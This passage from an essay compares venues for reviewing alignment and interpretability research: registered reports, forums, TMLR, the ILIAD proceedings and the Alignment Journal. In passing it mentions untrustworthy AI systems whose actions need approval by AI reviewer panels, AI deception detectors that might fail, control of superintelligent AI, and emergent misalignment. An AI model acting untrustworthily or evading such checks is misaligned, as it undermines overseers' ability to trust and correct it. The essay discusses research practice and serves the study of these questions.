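Most tool building is also a bad fit for registered reports, because developers learn what a library should do while they build it. Even in psychology, people disagree about whether preregistration can apply to developing methods, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021). Researchers could still register the evaluation of a finished tool, such as a speed comparison. One of the completed papers from the 2021 workshop was a benchmark for reinforcement learning.

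### Cheap experiments and changing models

A team can secretly run a cheap experiment first and register it only if it works. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but argues that low costs make it more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and report only one. The template's questions about pilots make cheating riskier, but they rely on honest answers. A journal could protect itself better by requiring a test on a model released after in-principle acceptance, or on questions that an outsider wrote and kept secret.

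Another option is to hide existing results from the reviewers. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends this for research on search and recommendation systems. Reviewers make their decision from a version of the paper without results, then see the full paper. Authors don't have to wait before starting work, but reviewers can't improve the experiment, and authors can still choose their most flattering analysis.

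Delay is a bigger problem in AI than in psychology. Chambers and Tzavella say that Stage 1 typically delays the start of a study by several months, and by then a company may have replaced the model. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For commercial models, Vaccaro recommends recording the version and access date and saving every output, since companies can change a model without renaming it. Researchers can also name a backup model in their plan in case the original disappears. That works for a claim about language models in general, but a warning about one company's current chatbot shouldn't wait for Stage 1. The 2021 workshop's 33-day review shows that the process can be faster, at least for short proposals.

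Søgaard and colleagues also argue that one negative result may provide very little information. One good example is enough to show that a technique sometimes works, but a researcher would have to test every reasonable version to show that it never works. Stage 1 reviewers should therefore approve a plan only if a failure would be informative. In the attention head example, a failure would count against a specific claim about how to find an influential head.

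Because registration takes effort, Søgaard and colleagues would require it only where a false result could do serious harm, such as in medicine or law. Some safety studies probably qualify, because a company could release a dangerous model if it relied on a lie detector that didn't work.

When a commenter asked whether the new Alignment Journal would accept papers based on their experimental setup, an editor called this a low priority given its cost. The editor expected publication bias to be less of a problem in the foundational and conceptual work the journal wants than in experimental psychology or economics, and compared the idea to preregistering numerical mathematics papers. This is reasonable for theory, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author hoped to find, but less convincing for experiments on language models, where Vaccaro got opposite answers by changing a few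 settings.

The editor was open to evidence that alignment research has a serious publication bias problem, but nobody seems to have measured it. Someone could start by counting how many interpretability papers confirm their first hypothesis, as Scheel and colleagues did for psychology papers. If nearly all of them did, as in psychology, the journal would have a good reason to reconsider.

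## Forums and journals with other criteria

Conferences and in-person workshops have limited room, so their reviewers must judge whether a paper deserves a place. Forums and online journals don't have this limit. Some journals have dropped novelty as a requirement, and their reviewers judge only whether a paper's claims are well supported and whether anyone would want to read it. These criteria could suit a sound paper that reports a phenomenon or presents a tool, as long as someone competent still checks it.

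### How forum readers judge a post

Anyone can join LessWrong. The Alignment Forum is a linked site for approved members, whose posts appear on both. Moderators look over newcomers' first posts, but nobody reviews research before it goes up. The judging comes afterwards:

1. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes count for more if they come from users whose own writing has done well. Alignment Forum members' votes also produce a separate score.
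2. Readers comment, and vote on each other's comments twice, once for quality and once for agreement.
3. Moderators feature a few posts, which they call curating them.
4. About a year later, in the yearly review, users nominate posts, write reviews of them and vote for the best.

For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by the LessWrong user evhub, is a public adaptation of an internal Anthropic document. The essay has a score of 416 on LessWrong and 137 on the Alignment Forum, with 100 comments. Moderators curated it, and a prediction market gave it a 25% chance of reaching the top fifty in the yearly review for 2025.

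Forum scores are better evidence of interest than of accuracy. A post gets only one kind of vote, so a reader who finds an experiment fascinating but badly controlled has to choose between an upvote and a downvote. The comments are usually more informative if an expert writes one.

The yearly review is the most unusual part because forum users return to a post when they know whether other people built on it. Apart from a few awards for old papers, conferences judge a paper once, before anyone has had a chance to use it. Looking back is especially useful for judging tools. The review is also a chance for authors to be frank about their own work, as Nanda was about the grokking project.

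### Attempts at formal review

In the LessWrong thread *Review AI alignment posts*, an organiser of the yearly review asked for help in turning it into a proper review of alignment research. The organisers had let people nominate work published elsewhere, but had done little to promote this option. The organiser guessed that some leading researchers could write good reviews but were busy and didn't expect reviewing to achieve anything.

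Shah doubted that forum commenters could judge a paper's details and wasn't excited about extending the yearly review to alignment research. Farquhar wanted a funded journal that would pay for thorough reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Ideally, it would also have prediction markets on each paper's eventual impact and give more weight to reviewers who forecast well.

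Another commenter had heard several ideas for journals and conferences, but none had happened, mostly because people were busy or didn't know how to do it well. Shimi and two collaborators published a couple of detailed reviews of Alignment Forum posts in 2021, but the series doesn't seem to have lasted.

The forums have had plenty of proposals for formal review but too few reviewers. Conferences have the same shortage, but they can require authors to review in return for having their own papers considered, which a forum can't easily do.

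### Fast comments, unevenly spread

A forum post is public the same day and may get its first comments within hours. Preprints become public just as quickly, so the forum's advantage is the comments. Forum writers found the problem with the geometry of concepts, and forum readers raised a good point about which layer the sparse autoencoder probes used.

But attention depends a lot on who the author is. The user evhub thanked 19 people for discussion and feedback, including several well-known alignment researchers. A student with a strange result doesn't have these contacts, and might get six votes and no comments. Nobody seems to have measured this, though a researcher could take a random sample of a year's experimental posts and count how many drew at least one comment about the method.

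Farquhar doubted an argument he had heard, that alignment researchers already get enough criticism by sending drafts to their peers. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable and takes work to use, so he expected researchers to seek less of it than they should. He worried about cliques that feel good about their own work and don't engage with other researchers' concerns.

Voting could make this worse. If most readers already expect advanced AI to be dangerous, they may be quicker to praise a report of alarming behaviour than a careful study that finds none.

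Forum review also earns little credit outside the field. According to *An Alignment Journal*, universities regard it as informal, so experts who review on forums generally get no reward. An official who wants to cite a result usually needs a peer-reviewed paper, however good the comments under a post are.

### Comments printed with the article

Anthropic publishes its own articles on its Transformer Circuits website and invites criticism of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), about how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, ends with comments from researchers at other organisations. Several of these researchers had reproduced some of its results.

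A replication is much better evidence than a reviewer's score, because someone else ran the experiment and got the same result. Replication also suits papers that report a phenomenon, where the first question is whether the effect is real.

However, Anthropic's researchers chose whom to invite and had already discussed early results with them, so a hostile critic was unlikely to be included. The experiments also used tiny models that anyone could train. Outsiders can't repeat a study of the internals of Anthropic's commercial models, because they don't have access to them. An unknown team would also struggle to find any volunteers.

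### Continuous reviewing

In the ACL position paper *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for criticism to continue long after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other.

Both studies looked at small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be ways of shuffling five cards, and combining two means doing one shuffle after the other. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks turned each element into a matrix and in effect multiplied the matrices, much as the grokking model combined rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks instead sorted the elements into subsets called cosets. Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two explanations together in a third paper in 2025. Lan and colleagues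 say that both explanations were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

Small choices of method matter a great deal in this field. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies the signals of one component, $k$, from a run on a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, into a run on a corrupted prompt, which it doesn't. The researcher then calculates

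$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ copied in}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

where $F$ measures how well the model does. A large $\Delta_F(k)$ suggests that the component contributes to the right answer. But the ranking of components can depend on the choice of $F$.

Suppose the corrupted model gives the right answer a probability of 1% on each of two prompts. Copying in component A raises this to 10% on both, while copying in component B raises it to 30% on one prompt and leaves the other at 1%. B looks more important if $F$ is the average probability, with a gain of 14.5 percentage points against 9 for A, but A looks more important if $F$ is the average log-odds, with a gain of 2.4 against 1.9 for B. Both measures are defensible, so two teams could report different components as more important and both pass review.

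Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform with three parts:

- A place to post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small results that wouldn't fill a paper. People can add to these or revise them at any time. At present, such results are scattered across chat servers, social media and private messages.
- Guidelines that the community writes and keeps revising, such as testing a method on random data or trying several kinds of corrupted prompt.
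- A record of which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on.

Lan and colleagues compare the platform to LessWrong with extra functions. The guidelines are probably the most useful part for conferences, because reviewers who don't know the field could consult them. A reviewer who had a rule about random data might have caught the geometry problem before ICLR selected the paper for a talk. Lan and colleagues want the rules to be minimal and not a definitive checklist, since a study can pass every item and still be wrong.

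The opening example is weaker than it looks, because researchers exposed the contradiction and resolved it through ordinary papers within about two years. A platform might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but reconciling the explanations would still have required new research.

Lan and colleagues recognise that getting people to take part is the bigger difficulty. A commenter in the LessWrong thread had worked on an earlier attempt to adapt OpenReview for more open reviewing. The project became too complicated for the engineering time available.

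### TMLR drops novelty

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is an online journal founded in 2022 that accepts submissions all year. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers answer two questions:

1. Does accurate and convincing evidence support the paper's claims?
2. Would some of the journal's readers be interested in the findings, and does the paper explain them clearly?

The most important question for TMLR reviewers is whether the evidence supports a paper's claims. When it falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce the claim. Reviewers also consider whether some readers would be interested, and if unsure, they should generally assume so. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't beat a benchmark.

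To illustrate the difference these criteria make, the table shows how some likely objections would affect an invented report that four chatbots check their arithmetic less often after the user thanks them.

| Reviewer's objection | At a typical conference | At TMLR |
|---|---|---|
| The paper offers no fix | May lower the score for significance | No reason to reject |
| The experiments use only familiar methods | May lower the score for originality | No reason to reject |
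| Four models are too few for a claim about chatbots in general | A fair reason to reject | A fair reason, but the authors can limit the claim to these four |
| There is no comparison with other polite phrases | A fair reason to reject | A fair reason until the authors add one or drop the claim that thanks are the cause |
| The effect is too minor to matter | A fair reason to reject | A reason only if hardly anyone would learn from it |

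When *Nature* reviewed the emergent misalignment paper, Referee 2 doubted its significance. Those doubts would have mattered little at TMLR, but the request for controls with ordinary numbers would have been just as important. TMLR's criteria should also help tool papers. A team that claims its library runs an experiment twenty times faster has to prove the speedup, but doesn't have to argue that the programming is original.

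TMLR still limits what it publishes. In its own example, reviewers can reject a class report that reruns a paper's experiments if it contains no wider lesson. A systematic study of when the original method works could pass.

The drawback is that employers can learn less about a paper's importance from its acceptance by TMLR. To address this, the journal gives labels such as "Featured" and "Outstanding" to papers that seem especially significant. Somebody still has to make that subjective judgement, but papers without a label remain published.

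TMLR papers can still reach a conference audience, since most of the journal papers that NeurIPS is presenting this December come from TMLR. One of them, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is about finding circuits in models. Another, *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, seems to report a phenomenon in recurrent neural networks. These presentations don't show how much a hiring committee values a TMLR paper.

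A journal that doesn't cap the number of papers it accepts still has a limited number of reviewers. Machine-written papers are a particular danger for a journal that requires only sound claims and some interest to readers. TMLR now warns that a paper produced with little or no human involvement is unlikely to meet the interest criterion, at least with current AI systems.

A neighbouring field is also moving away from deadlines. In October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began accepting papers year-round. It had previously reviewed them in one batch for an annual conference, so organisers often assigned reviewers by availability rather than expertise. Editors will now choose reviewers for each paper, and researchers whose papers are accepted will still present at the conference. Interpretability researchers who want their own conference could copy this arrangement, but they would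 need to recruit editors.

### Lessons from the ILIAD proceedings

ILIAD is a conference series on the mathematical and conceptual side of alignment. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in 2024, and the organisers then tried to publish a peer-reviewed collection. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) is their candid account of that attempt.

They published nine papers, but took more than eight months, which they called "silly". They now think two months should be the maximum. The work was a burden because it wasn't anyone's main priority, and they found it hard to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good.

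The organisers' most instructive mistake was to assign reviewers at random. Each person who submitted a paper reviewed two others, often outside their expertise. Critics of conferences complain of the same problem, and it arose here even though the event was devoted entirely to alignment, because "alignment" covers subjects as far apart as decision theory and statistical physics.

For the second collection, in 2025, the organisers paid $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. This cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the promptness was due to the money rather than the conference deadline.

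The organisers generally didn't want papers that existing journals already handled well, and gave "almost all interpretability" as an example. Although they are sympathetic to alignment research and critical of academic publishing, they didn't think interpretability lacked places to publish.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a more ambitious attempt, with two managing editors, a board of eight senior editors and its own software. Editors look for reviewers with the right expertise rather than assigning them at random. Researchers can also nominate themselves to review a paper they see on the journal's website. Someone who volunteers for a particular paper will probably read it more carefully than someone who has been assigned many, though editors will have to watch for volunteers who are friends or rivals of the authors.

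The founders' starting proposal for paying reviewers works out as

$$\text{payment} = q\,(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a$$

dollars, where $p$ is the number of pages and $w$ is how many weeks early the review arrives, counting from a four-week deadline. An excellent review has $q = 2$ and an ordinary one $q = 1$. If the reviewer also writes the public summary, $a = 1$; otherwise it is 0. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one that was two weeks early and led to the summary would earn $1,500.

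The founders think about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, reviewing all of ICLR's 2026 submissions would cost about $59 million, so the plan is realistic for a small journal but probably not for a large conference. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students, can't accept the money.

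Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. This rewards good reviewers, but it doesn't expose someone who unfairly gets a good paper rejected, because the journal doesn't name the reviewers of rejected papers. The founders acknowledge this weakness.

#### The reviewer's abstract

Each accepted paper will also appear with a summary by one of its reviewers, next to the authors' abstract. In the trial with the second ILIAD collection, reviewers were asked to write 150 to 500 words on the paper's content, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They had to describe specific flaws instead of just calling something weak. Authors could ask for changes, and there was very little conflict.

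One of these summaries describes a result about random neural networks as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but a useful one. A conference reviewer might recommend rejecting the paper because the extension is straightforward. Another summary, by Rif Saurous, is about a theoretical model in which general abilities appear abruptly once a network is large enough. Saurous points out that the paper doesn't explain why this happens, and that it is unclear how far to believe the model.

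This format would suit phenomenon reports well. A reviewer could warn readers that an effect has no known cause, or that it appeared in only four models, without having to decide whether that justifies rejecting the paper.

#### What the journal will publish

Unfortunately for the authors of phenomenon reports, the Alignment Journal will probably reject most of them without review. It judges papers on correctness, insight and value, and a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The Alignment Journal lists these among the papers it will normally turn away:

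- interpretability results that report what researchers found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmark and dataset papers

A strict reading of the first rule might exclude the GPT-2 circuit study, which ICLR accepted. It might also exclude a software library, since it is hard to present one as a claim that doesn't depend on any particular model. The journal does welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", so a report like the one on emergent misalignment could get a review if it made a general enough claim.

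The journal's editors started with foundational work because they believed conferences served it worst, which fits the examples that Shimi and Carey gave. As a result, the journal, which is the main new venue for alignment research, does little for the two kinds of paper that this dispute is mostly about.

When the founders announced the journal, they said they had no initial plan to publish replications, because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. The journal now invites refutations of published results, so a failed replication that overturns an important claim might qualify, but a successful one probably wouldn't. The journal doesn't require strict novelty and will consider good syntheses of existing work.

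#### Progress so far

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal, which had previously invited selected papers, was open to everyone. At that point its website showed four papers under review and none published. The journal had filled three of the nine reviewer places for those papers, and two papers had no reviewers yet.

Three of the four are mainly mathematical. For instance, one is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no member is fully trustworthy. The fourth reviews the limitations of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

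It is too early to judge the journal by these numbers. Its founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but they expected to be slower at first. The editors and advisers include professors at MIT and Stanford, which should help its reputation. But the founders have announced core funding only for the first year, and a new journal normally needs much longer than that to build a reputation that impresses employers.

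### How the venues compare

In the table below, E marks a cell based on evidence (a measurement, a documented case or a venue's written rules), and J marks a judgement, often based on testimony. Much of the evidence comes from a single venue or case, so a point marked E may not hold everywhere.

| | Conferences | Workshops | Registered reports | Forums | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 120 to 141 days in recent cycles (E) | 35 days at the 2026 interpretability workshop (E) | Usually months before a study can start, but 33 days in a NeurIPS trial (E) | Public at once; expert comments in hours or never (J) | Over 8 months for the first ILIAD collection (E) |
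| Reviewer expertise | Patchy for small subfields (J) | Specialists, at the interpretability workshop (E) | Depends on the editor (J) | Excellent on some posts, absent on others (J) | Good if editors can recruit specialists (J) |
| Error checking | Two committees mostly raise different points (E) | Lighter than at conferences (J) | More rigorous papers in psychology, though not from a randomised trial (E) | Caught a problem that ICLR missed (E) | Should be strong at TMLR, where evidence is the main test (J) |
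| Recognition outside the field | High; ICLR acceptance helps authors get jobs (E) | Low to moderate (J) | A full publication, but unfamiliar in machine learning (J) | Low (J) | Moderate for TMLR, little yet for the Alignment Journal (J) |
| Phenomenon reports | Some win prizes (E); the typical outcome is unclear (J) | Good for early results (J) | Good for confirming an effect, poor for discovering one (J) | Good for quick criticism (J) | Good fit at TMLR (J); the Alignment Journal turns many away (E) |
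| Tool papers | Software papers did better than others at ACL 2023 (E) | Explicitly welcome at the interpretability workshop (E) | Useful mainly for testing a finished tool (J) | Good for finding users (J) | Possible at TMLR (J); the Alignment Journal excludes benchmarks and datasets (E) |
| Replications | NeurIPS has a track for papers that TMLR has accepted (E) | Good for small studies (J) | Very good fit; about half of the hypotheses tested so far (E) | Easy to post, with little reward (J) | TMLR accepts those with wider lessons (E); the Alignment Journal had no initial plan to (E) |
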